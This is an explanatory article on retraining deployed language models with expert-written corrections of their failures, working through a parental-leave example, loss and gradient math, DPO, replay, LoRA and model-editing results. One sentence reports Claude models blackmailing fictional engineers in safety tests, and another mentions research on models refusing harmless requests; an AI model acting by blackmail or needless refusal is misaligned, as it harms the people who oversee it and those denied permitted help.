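# Retraining a language model on corrected failures: how it works and how far the fixes spread

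## What it means to retrain a model on its corrected failures

Retraining on corrected failures is a way to improve a language model that is already in use. Developers collect conversations in which the model replied badly, ask someone who knows the subject to write the reply it should have given, and train the model further on those replies. Companies often call this cycle a "data flywheel". The method is attractive because the training examples come from questions users really ask and cover areas where the model is weak. It is less clear how far the fixes spread and what else they change.

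A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are up to hundreds of billions of numbers. Developers set these by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adjusts the weights for some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training data are prompts paired with replies, and training makes each reply more probable after its prompt. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, notes that these replies are often human-generated "ground truth". A reference reply is one that an expert writes for a conversation that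 went wrong.

In an invented example, a company with staff in the United States and Canada has an assistant that answers their questions about pay and benefits. An employee writes that she works in the Toronto office and asks how much parental leave she can take. The assistant answers 12 weeks, which is the company's limit for American staff, but its staff in Ontario can take up to 60. A benefits specialist reads the saved conversation and writes the right reply: "You work in Ontario, so the Ontario policy applies. You can take up to 60 weeks." The corrected example consists of the employee's question and the specialist's reply, without the assistant's wrong answer.

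Real failures can look much the same. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one from an in-house assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA runs for more than 30,000 employees. An employee asked, "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The software sent the question to its component for holiday calendars instead of the one for company policies, and the assistant replied only that it had too little information to answer.

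### From the log to the release

The loop begins with a record of what happened. The question and answer alone are often not enough, because many assistants are chains of components in which one rewrites the question, another searches for documents, and the last writes the answer. NVIDIA therefore logs the question and answer along with the rewritten question, the component that handled it, the documents the search returned, the prompts, and the results of safety checks. A developer can then tell whether the Toronto employee got the American rule because the search returned the American handbook or because the model misread the Canadian one. The two faults need different repairs. Logs also hold personal data, and Shukla and colleagues found that company restrictions on storing complete questions and answers limited what they could analyse.

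Finding the failures takes more work than saving them. User complaints take no work to collect, but they are sparse. NVIDIA's team had 1,224 ratings from employees, including 495 thumbs-down from the first three months. At some 2,000 questions a week, that is a complaint about roughly one answer in fifty. Human review is more dependable but very slow. The team read 250 of the 495 disliked answers looking for one kind of error and concluded that the procedure would not scale. So developers also use automated judges, which are language models instructed to grade another model's output. These judges raise false alarms. NVIDIA's judge flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong component, but only 32 were.

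Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, found that a small chatbot's uncertainty was a poor guide to which of its replies were bad. To catch nearly all the bad replies by flagging the least certain ones, they had to flag so many that about six flags in ten were wrong. A classifier given the user's next message (such as "What are you talking about?") did far better after training on only 1,000 labelled examples. It caught 84 percent of the bad replies, and 84 percent of its flags were right.

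The expert then writes the reference reply. This takes expertise because the assistant's "12 weeks" reads well, and only someone who knows the leave policies would see that it is wrong. A layperson's replacement could contain an error that is just as hard to notice. The conversation must also support the reply. If the employee had not mentioned Toronto, the right reference reply would have been to ask where she works, and training on "60 weeks" would have rewarded a guess.

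Training on the corrections alone is risky, so developers mix in other material. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes Fastino Labs' automated version of the loop for small models. When the system repairs a deployed model, corrected failures make up 40 to 60 percent of the training set. Another 25 to 35 percent are near misses, inputs that resemble a failure but have a different right answer. For the benefits assistant, a near miss would be the same question from an employee in Chicago, where the answer is still 12 weeks. Without that example, the model could fit the specialist's correction by telling everybody 60. The remaining 10 to 20 percent is replay, examples from the model's earlier training data that are included so it keeps what it could already do.

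Before release, developers test the new model on failures of the kind they meant to fix and on a regression set, which consists of questions the old model got right. Atreja and colleagues' system looks for the best-scoring model among those that break no more than two answers in the regression set. They chose a count because a percentage would allow more broken answers in a larger test, and they think even one systematic error in a live product deserves investigation. OpenAI advises developers to have their evaluations in place before they spend anything on fine-tuning. This makes sense, because a team that writes its tests afterwards will be inclined to test what it has just fixed.

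Careful developers release the new model gradually. Shukla and colleagues recommend giving it to a small group of users first, monitoring accuracy and complaints, and keeping a quick way to return to the old version. After the release, developers log the new model's conversations and repeat the process.

### What counts as a working fix

After retraining, the developers ask the assistant the Toronto employee's question again, word for word, and it answers 60 weeks. This proves little, because the training set contained that question. Users need the fix to generalise, meaning that the assistant also improves on questions outside the training set that call for the same repair. It is just as important that the update doesn't cause regressions, which are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it.

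Research on correcting single facts in a model defines both ideas precisely. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores a correction on reliability, generalization and locality. Reliability is the share of corrected questions for which the model now gives the corrected answer. Generalization is the same share for equivalent questions, such as rephrasings. Locality is the share of unrelated questions for which the model's answer has not changed.

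For the benefits assistant, the easiest test of generalisation is a reworded question, such as when someone in the Toronto office who is expecting a baby asks how long she can be away. Passing it is a modest achievement. Yao and colleagues note that the rephrasings in such tests often change only a few words, so they added harder questions.

A question from a colleague in Vancouver is a harder test. Suppose the company gives 55 weeks in British Columbia. If the assistant answers 55 instead of repeating 60, it has learned the rule behind the specialist's reply, which is to go by where the employee works, and not just a number. It can do this only if the British Columbia figure is in its weights or in documents that come with the question, because training on Toronto won't supply it. A wrong answer about Vancouver may therefore be due to a missing document rather than a failure of the training.

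To look for regressions, the developers might ask the assistant when the company pays overtime. If it used to answer correctly and now gets it wrong, the update has caused a regression, even though nobody changed anything related to payroll. It would also be a regression if the assistant used to correctly tell an employee in Chicago 12 weeks and now says 60. The Chicago mistake seems more likely because that question is almost identical to the one in training.

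Locality is similar to regression, but the locality score falls whenever the answer to an unrelated question changes, even from wrong to right, while a regression is always the loss of a right answer. Both measures depend on which questions are tested. If the regression set has no payroll questions, a new payroll error will go unnoticed until employees find it. Sometimes the damage is broad, such as when the assistant becomes worse at following instructions or at arithmetic, and researchers call this forgetting.

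### Other ways to correct a model

Developers can address failures in other ways, and the differences affect how to interpret the evidence. In training on ratings or preferences, people mark replies as good or bad or pick the better of two, without having to write a correct one. If both replies tell the Toronto employee 12 weeks, choosing between them doesn't teach the model that the correct answer is 60. Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and edit the prompt or the documents, by adding an instruction to check the employee's location or putting the missing Ontario policy where the search can find it. Or they can keep a memory of corrections outside the model and use software to look up the one that best matches each new question.

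Products combine these. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how customer-support staff at Airbnb choose between two suggested replies and flag knowledge the system failed to find. Both kinds of feedback go into retraining. The argument for changing the weights is partly about cost. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a fine-tuned model can work with shorter prompts because it no longer needs the examples in every request.

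OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends the core of the loop to customers, which is to add training examples that show the correct behaviour where a model still falls short. However, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. It has closed the platform to new users and will let existing users start training jobs only for the coming months. The closure does not affect work like that of NVIDIA and Fastino Labs, because they used models such as Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

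### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea predates ChatGPT. Robotics researchers had long used an algorithm called DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a learner's own mistakes lead to. For conversation, an early example is the "self-feeding chatbot" of 2019. When a user seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said. The system then saved the conversation up to the bad reply, with the user's suggestion as the training target. Hancock and colleagues measured how often the chatbot picked the right reply out of 20 candidates. Adding 60,000 of these suggestions to 20,000 examples of ordinary human conversation raised the figure from 30.3 to 37.8 percent. Adding them to 131,000 examples raised it by only about one point. The conversations were small talk, the users were not experts, and only about half of their suggestions would have worked word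 for word as replies. Still, the suggestions were better training material than the chatbot's own replies, which made it worse when added, even if users had seemed to like them.

Training on human-written replies then became the first stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write replies and to rank the model's. The written replies covered about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers trying earlier versions. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good behaviour from scratch rather than correcting particular bad replies. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations and then trained it on the rankings. During that later stage the model's scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation,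 and the team recovered much of the loss by mixing in text from the original training. The team called such losses an "alignment tax".

### Where the evidence comes from

Laboratories and companies have both studied whether these fixes spread and what they break, but several of the studies test similar methods instead of this one. Yao and colleagues repair isolated facts in the laboratory, with no conversation and no expert. The work on Meta's BlenderBot is closer to the method. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) trained on replacement replies from the chatbot's users and compared them with other kinds of feedback. For agents that operate software and phones, the correction is to one step in a long task. NVIDIA's experts corrected the choice of component, and Airbnb's support staff mostly expressed preferences.

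*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health. They also rated ChatGPT's replies and advised on policy, so the effect of the written replies is hard to isolate. Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers in safety tests, and in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained against this with invented scenarios and replies that Claude wrote. Fastino Labs tested its loop on artificial logs containing deliberate noise. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with a model that became better at estimating nutritional content through fine-tuning but lost general abilities in the process.

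## How one corrected reply changes the model

Once the benefits specialist has answered the Toronto employee's question, the team has a record with four parts.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Conversation | "I work in the Toronto office. How much parental leave can I take?" |
| Failed reply | "You can take up to 12 weeks." |
| Reference reply | "You work in Ontario, so the Ontario policy applies. You can take up to 60 weeks." |
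| Reason | The assistant applied the American policy to an employee in Ontario. |

The corrected example contains only the conversation and the reference reply. The developers use the reason for the failure to choose near misses, and they leave the failed reply in the log unless they also train on preferences.

### Cutting the conversation and masking the question

Logged conversations often continue after the failure. For example, the employee might have written "But I'm in Canada" and received an apology. Developers cut the conversation just before the failed reply and put the reference reply there. If they cut it after the complaint, they would train the model to give the right figure once somebody objects, and it would still first answer 12 to the next person in Toronto.

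The training text is now the question followed by the reference reply. The model computes a probability for every token in it, including the employee's words, but developers usually train only on the reply by giving the question's tokens a weight of zero, which is called masking. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model should learn to produce the assistant's response, not predict the user's question, and training on questions can lead it to memorise them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) masks the user's turns in longer conversations and trains on all of the assistant's. That is risky with a failure log because the assistant's earlier turns may be unchecked, so it is safer to mask everything except the reference reply.

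Masking the prompt is conventional but does not always give the best result. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training replies were short, giving the prompt a small weight (between 0.01 and 0.5) improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), masking lowered a Llama model's average score slightly, from 39.4 to 38.7. Corrected replies are often short, so a team could reasonably try a small weight. It should keep that weight fixed while comparing datasets, since a difference in masking could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in the data. *MathShikkha* (2026) does this when comparing bare answers with worked solutions as training replies.

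### The loss

Training needs a single number for how far the model is from producing the reference reply. That number is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the cut, $T$ is the number of tokens in the reference reply, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of reply tokens before it. The logarithm is natural. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and the lower its probability, the more it adds. The model always continues from the specialist's words rather than its own, which is called teacher forcing.

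Suppose the specialist is terse and the reference reply has just four tokens, "In Ontario, 60".

| Token | Probability | −log p | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.5 | 0.693 | 10% |
| Ontario | 0.1 | 2.303 | 32% |
| , | 0.8 | 0.223 | 3% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 3.912 | 55% |

The terms add up to 7.131, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.783. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.0008, so the old model would have written this reply about once in 1,250 attempts.

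More than half of the loss comes from "60", the token that the assistant got wrong. The loss measures how unexpected a token is, not how much it matters, so if the specialist had typed 600 by mistake, the typo would probably have made up most of the loss too.

Some newer methods therefore give less weight to tokens that the model finds improbable, on the theory that these are often noise. But a low probability can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge training is supposed to supply, as Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. In the four-token reply, multiplying each term by the model's probability for the token cuts the share of "60" from 55 to 9 percent, so training mostly reinforces the words around the correction. Xie and colleagues' own method compensates with the predictions of a second, teacher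 model. It did better than the alternatives in all ten of their tests, but those tests covered reasoning, not corrected failures.

### From the loss to the weights

To get probabilities, the model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Writing $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$, the probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the reference token at some position is $y$, the loss there is

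$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient says how fast the loss changes with each logit. Differentiating the second term gives $p_k$, and the first term contributes −1 for the reference token only. So

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target.

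Suppose that after "In Ontario," the old model gave "12" a probability of 0.90, "60" a probability of 0.02, and all other tokens a combined 0.08. The gradient is then 0.02 − 1 = −0.98 for the logit of "60" and +0.90 for the logit of "12". Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the logit of "60" up strongly and the logit of "12" down almost as strongly. The upward push at the comma is only 0.2, because the old model already gave the comma a probability of 0.8. Averaging over the reply divides all of these values by four. The push on "60" fades as its probability approaches 1.

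The model doesn't store its logits. It computes them afresh from its weights, so the weights are what training has to change. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network and finds, for each weight, how a slight change would affect the loss. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $\nabla L$ is the list of their gradients, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. The step shifts a great many weights slightly. It doesn't overwrite an entry for Toronto, because the model has no such entry. The model uses the same weights to answer everyone else.

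### What happens to the failed reply

This loss doesn't include the failed reply. Training lowered the probability of "12" because the old model had rated it probable, and would have done so even if "12" had been right. It would also have lowered any probability the old model gave to "sixty". Xie and colleagues make the general point that a token in the training data is rarely the only valid one.

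The push also applies only after the words "In Ontario,". If the assistant instead opens with "You can take up to", it is in a context that this training example did not cover, and "12" may still be the most likely continuation. Training has made that opening less likely but has not directly changed what follows it.

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred reply, and measured how the probability of other replies changed for 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the trained reply became more probable at first and less probable later, while ungrammatical replies became less probable throughout. Ren attributes this to two competing effects. Making one reply more probable also raises the probability of similar replies, but it lowers the probability of all other replies because probabilities must sum to one.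 The first effect weakens as the model learns the trained reply, and the second then outweighs it. A failed reply can closely resemble its correction. For example, "You can take up to 12 weeks" differs by one number from the end of the specialist's full answer, so it may well become more probable early in training.

Preference training deals with the failed reply directly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, each training item pairs a preferred reply $y^+$ with a rejected one $y^-$. For a failure log, these would be the specialist's reply and the assistant's. The loss is

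$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a positive setting, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gradient pulls the specialist's reply up, just as in fine-tuning, and pushes the assistant's reply down with equal strength. Both forces shrink as the gap between the replies widens.

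The loss depends only on that gap, so it can improve even when the right reply becomes less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the right reply falls by 1 and that of the wrong reply falls by 3, the gap grows by 2 and the loss improves. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several analyses in which DPO often lowered the probability of the preferred reply.

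Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training pushes down a token that was already improbable, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong answer "12" a probability of 90 percent, "60" 9 percent and the outdated figure "17" 1 percent, and training pushes down only "17". One large step, with a learning rate of 1 on the logits, lowers "17" to 0.2 percent, but it also raises "12" to 96 percent and cuts "60" to 4 percent.

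Pairing each rejected reply with a preferred one only partly offsets the squeezing. Where the two replies first differ, they still share the same context, so the squeezing cancels out. After that point the contexts differ, and Ren shows in a small simulation that the squeezing can build up over a long reply.

Failure logs have an advantage here because the rejected replies came from the model itself, so they start out probable. They lose that advantage if the log comes from an older model, or if training continues long after the failed reply has become rare. Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on both replies first, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 69 percent of comparisons with an ordinary one after four passes of DPO. For the benefits assistant, though, this method would mean first training the model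 to say 12 weeks in Toronto. Ren also warns against using it when the rejected reply contains anything harmful.

It's also unclear how much the rejected replies contribute. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of preferred and rejected replies in a Pythia model trained with DPO. On material like the training data, most of the effect came from the preferred replies. The rejected replies clearly mattered only on out-of-distribution material, and only late in training.

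### Why the change reaches other questions

Suppose the developers take one small step on the Toronto correction and want to know how it affects some other question. Let $g_{\text{fix}}$ be the gradient of the specialist's reply, meaning the list that shows, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise the reply's average log-probability. Since the loss is minus that average, the step changes the weights by $\eta\,g_{\text{fix}}$. Let $g_{\text{other}}$ be the same kind of list for the right answer to the other question. For a small step, the change in that answer's log-probability is approximately

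$$\Delta\log p_{\text{other}} \approx \eta\; g_{\text{other}}\cdot g_{\text{fix}}$$

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The correction helps the other answer if the product is positive, harms it if the product is negative, and has very little effect if the product is near zero. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses this product to define transfer and interference between training examples.

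A toy model with three weights illustrates the formula. It can answer questions about leave only with "12" or "60". Weight $a$ applies when the question mentions Ontario, weight $b$ applies to every leave question, and weight $c$ applies only to overtime. The logit of "60" minus the logit of "12" is $a+b$ for Toronto and $b$ for Chicago. At the start, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is −3.89, so "60" has a probability of 2 percent in both cities.

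For the Toronto correction, the gradient is (0.98, 0.98, 0). One step at a learning rate of 0.1 has these effects on three other questions:

| Question and right answer | Gradient (a, b, c) | Dot product | Change in log-probability | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, reworded: 60 | (0.98, 0.98, 0) | 1.92 | +0.192 | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| Overtime | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
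| Chicago: 12 | (0, −0.02, 0) | −0.02 | −0.002 | 98.0% → 97.8% |

The reworded question improves as much as the original, and the overtime answer does not change. The probability of the right answer for Chicago falls by a fifth of a percentage point, and the loss grows because each further step on the Toronto correction raises $a$ and $b$ equally. When "60" reaches 90 percent for Toronto, the right answer for Chicago has dropped to 70 percent. If training continues until Toronto reaches 99 percent, Chicago's right answer drops to 41 percent, and the assistant will tell its American staff 60 weeks more than half the time.

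So generalisation and regression have the same source. Raising $b$ helps correct the answer to the reworded question, but it also makes the answer for Chicago wrong. Training on the Toronto example alone changes both weights because both changes reduce the loss. If the training set also contains the Chicago question as a near miss, that question's gradient starts to push $b$ back down as soon as the probability of "12" begins to fall, and the correction ends up depending on $a$.

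Ren found the same pattern in a real, though small, network that recognises handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network assigned a higher probability to 4 when given an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its predictions for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

For language models, Ren and Sutherland break the effect of training on one reply into three factors that determine how predictions change for another prompt. The first is the model's prediction minus the target, which drives the change. The second is how similar the two prompts are, measured by the model's gradients rather than a reader's judgment. The third keeps the probabilities summing to one. They use this to suggest why fine-tuning can make some hallucinations worse. In Ren's experiments, the right reply to one training question became steadily more probable as a reply to a different training question,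 where it made no sense. Each reply became more probable through its own training and through its resemblance to the others. Ren presents this as a hypothesis, but it is worrying for a team that trains on a batch of similar corrections, such as leave limits for a dozen provinces and states.

Gradients from ordinary text also sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) found slight agreement between news and film reviews (+0.07) and slight conflict between film reviews and Wikipedia text (−0.03). Gradients from unrelated subjects don't always score zero, as they should in theory. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) describes interference between tasks caused by "attention sinks", tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention whatever the text is about. The overtime answer is therefore safer than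 the Chicago one, but a fix could still damage it. How often single fixes do such damage in practice has to be measured.

### Where the approximation stops holding

The formula is a linear approximation that ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it is accurate for one small step and less accurate for a large one. It is also less accurate over many steps, because the gradients change. In the toy model, the formula predicts that the first step will lower Chicago's log-probability by 0.002, and a thousand such steps would lower it by about 2. But the actual drop per step starts tiny, grows as the Chicago answer weakens, and shrinks once Toronto is nearly certain, so no single calculation at the start would have predicted the 41 percent.

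Ren assumes that the ranking of which prompts affect each other most stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than constant gradients. It is more plausible for light fine-tuning than for training that reshapes the model's internal representations, where he says the analysis is less certain to be useful. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) give this view some support in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They find that when fine-tuning explicitly keeps the weights close to their old values, it behaves much like training a linear model, for which the straight-line estimate works well.

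The effect is also hard to calculate in practice. Most training software uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the plain dot product is slightly inaccurate. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, however, allowing for Adam made no useful difference. Calculating the effect for whole replies also takes a lot of computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses Ren and Sutherland's formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, applies it only to the first token of the reply. For the benefits assistant, that token would be "You" or "In", so the calculation would leave out the number of weeks.

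A more basic limit is that a reply's probability doesn't measure its quality. Ren acknowledges that a model can become more confident in certain right replies without becoming more capable. His language models also had at most about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. The dot product is best used to explain why a fix spread or caused damage and to choose which questions to test, not as a substitute for testing them.

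### Holding the rest of the model in place

Because a step on the correction alone moves whatever weights reduce its loss, developers add terms that resist unwanted movement. A full version of the objective is

$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{fix}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) + \mu\,D(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The first term is the loss on the corrected examples and near misses. The second is the same kind of loss on replay data, and the third is a penalty for drifting from the old model. The settings $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third terms. Many teams use only one of these two terms, and some use neither.

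Replay often has no explicit $\lambda$, because mixing old examples into the training set has the same effect. If replay makes up 15 percent of the examples, as it might in Atreja and colleagues' system, $\lambda$ is about 0.18 (15 divided by 85). Replay works like the Chicago question. An example that the model still handles well has a small gradient and barely affects training, but if the right answer becomes less likely, the gradient grows and training raises its probability again. This works especially smoothly if the replies are on-policy, meaning that the old model wrote them, because they are already probable under that model and don't push it towards another writer's style. However, replay protects only the examples it contains and behaviour that shares gradients with them.

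The drift penalty can be computed without right answers. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the old and new models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when they are identical. Another is the squared distance between the old and new weights, which Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use. Xie and colleagues show that a Kullback–Leibler penalty amounts to softening the target. With $\mu$ at 0.25, the target becomes a blend of 80 percent specialist and 20 percent old model. In the toy model, the target for "60" in Toronto then drops from 100 percent to about 80. Training stops there, and Chicago's right answer stays at 78 percent instead of falling to 41, but one Toronto employee in five still gets the wrong number. A team can avoid much of this conflict by applying the penalty only to prompts where it wants to keep the old behaviour.

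A more direct approach is to alter the step itself. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes storing gradients from earlier tasks and removing any part of each new step along them. The step's dot product with those gradients is then zero, and only the smaller, squared terms remain. Like replay, this protects only the tasks for which someone has stored a gradient.

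### Adapters, learning rate and passes

Developers can also limit which weights change and by how much. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the old weights and trains a small addition to them. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. The 16 is the rank, and a lower rank leaves fewer directions in which the model can change.

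This reduces the compute needed for training. Atreja and colleagues train Llama and Qwen models with LoRA in 10 to 30 minutes. The change is also easy to undo, because removing the addition restores the old model exactly. But the addition is active for every question, including the one from Chicago, and a small number of trained weights can still have a large effect, as two did in the toy model.

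The learning rate sets the size of each step. If it is too high, the straight-line estimate fails and the model can change in ways the gradients didn't indicate. A lower rate makes training more predictable, but to first order, halving it halves both the benefit to the reworded Toronto question and the harm to the Chicago one. To improve the ratio of benefit to harm, the developers have to change the data, the penalty or the set of weights they train.

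The number of passes through the training set, or epochs, determines how many steps the model takes. With 400 examples in batches of 8, three passes make 150 steps. Each extra pass tends to improve the trained reply less and harm other replies more. In the toy model, raising Toronto from 90 to 99 percent lowered Chicago by 29 percentage points. In Ren's results, rephrasings of the trained reply also lost probability late in training, as the model increasingly fit the exact wording.

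The right number of training passes varies by job. Atreja and colleagues note that replies with written-out reasoning need more passes than bare answers, and that larger datasets may need a lower learning rate. Their system trains and tests a model with each promising combination of these settings instead of trying to predict the best one, and it reduces the number of passes when it detects overfitting.

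## Repairing single errors: what spreads and what is lost

The dot product predicts that a correction will help some questions and harm others. To measure both effects, researchers have corrected real models, often one error at a time. Much of this work belongs to a field called model editing. Yao and colleagues use the field's standard test, which scores reliability, generalization and locality. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that still names Theresa May as Britain's prime minister. After the correction, it should answer "Boris Johnson" whether the question says "prime minister of the UK" or "UK PM", and its answer about which team Lionel Messi plays for should not change.

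Mitchell and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning on a single example with their own method, which trains small extra networks to reshape the gradient of a correction. Fine-tuning ran until the model gave the new answer, for at most 100 steps. Even so, a T5 model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the new answer only 58 percent of the time, averaged over the corrected questions and their rewordings. It had trouble with some of the rewordings. A T5 with 11 billion parameters reached 87 percent, and their own method reached 88 and 89 percent on the two models. Accuracy on other questions fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. However, these models may not have been fully trained for question answering, in which case the extra practice could have hidden some damage.

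A drift penalty reduced the damage, but fewer corrections succeeded. In GPT-Neo, a model that continues text, the penalty cut the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) from 0.195 to 0.026, while the success rate of the corrections fell from 55 to 40 percent.

Tests for damage are also easy to pass when their questions are chosen at random. After a correction about the president of Mexico, one edited model gave the same name for the vice president. Its earlier answer was wrong too, so counting lost right answers would miss the change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, therefore defined a correction's scope as all the inputs whose right answer it changes, and wrote test questions near the edge of that scope. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is inside the scope but needs a different answer from the one in training. A question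 about the USS Sumner looks similar to a correction about the USS Lawrence but is outside its scope. The Chicago question is just outside the scope of the benefits assistant's correction.

### Fixing errors as they arrive

A deployed model needs many corrections, and each one acts on weights that earlier ones have already changed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, simulated this with BART-base, a model of about 140 million parameters. They first trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages of text, and then gave it 100 rounds of 64 questions each. The first round came entirely from SQuAD, and later rounds drew increasingly on a shifting mixture of other collections, such as trivia and web searches. After each round, they trained the model on the questions it had just got wrong.

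They compared plain fine-tuning with several kinds of replay, which drew on both SQuAD and the errors corrected so far. Random replay picks old examples by chance. A targeted version first trains a trial copy of the model on the new errors, then picks, from 1,024 old examples, those on which the copy has the highest loss. For reference, they also retrained the original model once on all of its errors together, along with some SQuAD data. The first row of the table is an average over the rounds, and the other rows give the results at the end.

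| Percent correct | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Random replay | Targeted replay | One combined retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New errors, right after training on them | 0 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| SQuAD questions | 80.3 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| Earlier questions from the rounds | 36.1 | 77.7 | 86.5 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Incoming questions, before training on them | 35.4 | 53.5 | 55.3 | 55.9 | – |
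| Held-out questions from the same collections | 31.3 | 48.9 | 52.7 | 50.8 | 56.2 |

Plain fine-tuning fixed nearly every error at once, and the model improved on questions it had never seen. But it lost 14 points on SQuAD, the task it was built for, and the loss was still growing when the experiment stopped. Replay prevented most or all of that loss and fixed almost as many errors. A drift penalty that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks did slightly better than replay on held-out questions, at 53.3 percent, but kept only 68.6 percent on SQuAD. Combining replay with a simple penalty on weight changes gave the best overall score among the round-by-round methods.

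The single combined retraining did better on every measure that allows a fair comparison except the immediate repair rate. This is encouraging for companies, which usually collect failures for a while and then retrain. The comparison is slightly uneven because the combined retraining had more corrections to learn from. It used the original model's errors, about 4,100 over the 100 rounds, while the continually fine-tuned model made about 3,000.

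The held-out questions came from the same collections as the corrected errors. The gain from 31 to 49 percent therefore shows that a model can adapt to new kinds of questions after about 3,000 corrections, but not how far any one correction spread.

### Which answers a fix breaks

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, looked more closely at the damage. They used BART0 (400 million parameters) and two versions of FLAN-T5 (780 million and 3 billion), all already trained to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks. They collected questions that the models got wrong, trained the models on them one after another, and then tested the models on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks in their earlier training.

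One of their cases shows how hard it is to predict the damage. FLAN-T5 got a multiple-choice question about public relations wrong, and Jin and Ren trained it to answer "Behavior study" instead of "Media Release". (The correction itself looks doubtful, since the question asks which option is not a type of research.) Afterwards, the model no longer recognised "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates.

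The logits explain why. On the public relations question, training lowered the logit of "duplicates" by 3.78 and that of "not" by 3.38. This did no harm, because neither word was a likely answer there. About a tenth of the change carried over to the question about duplicates, where the two words were almost tied. "Duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26, which was enough to reverse their order. A specialist choosing near misses by subject would not have thought to include this question.

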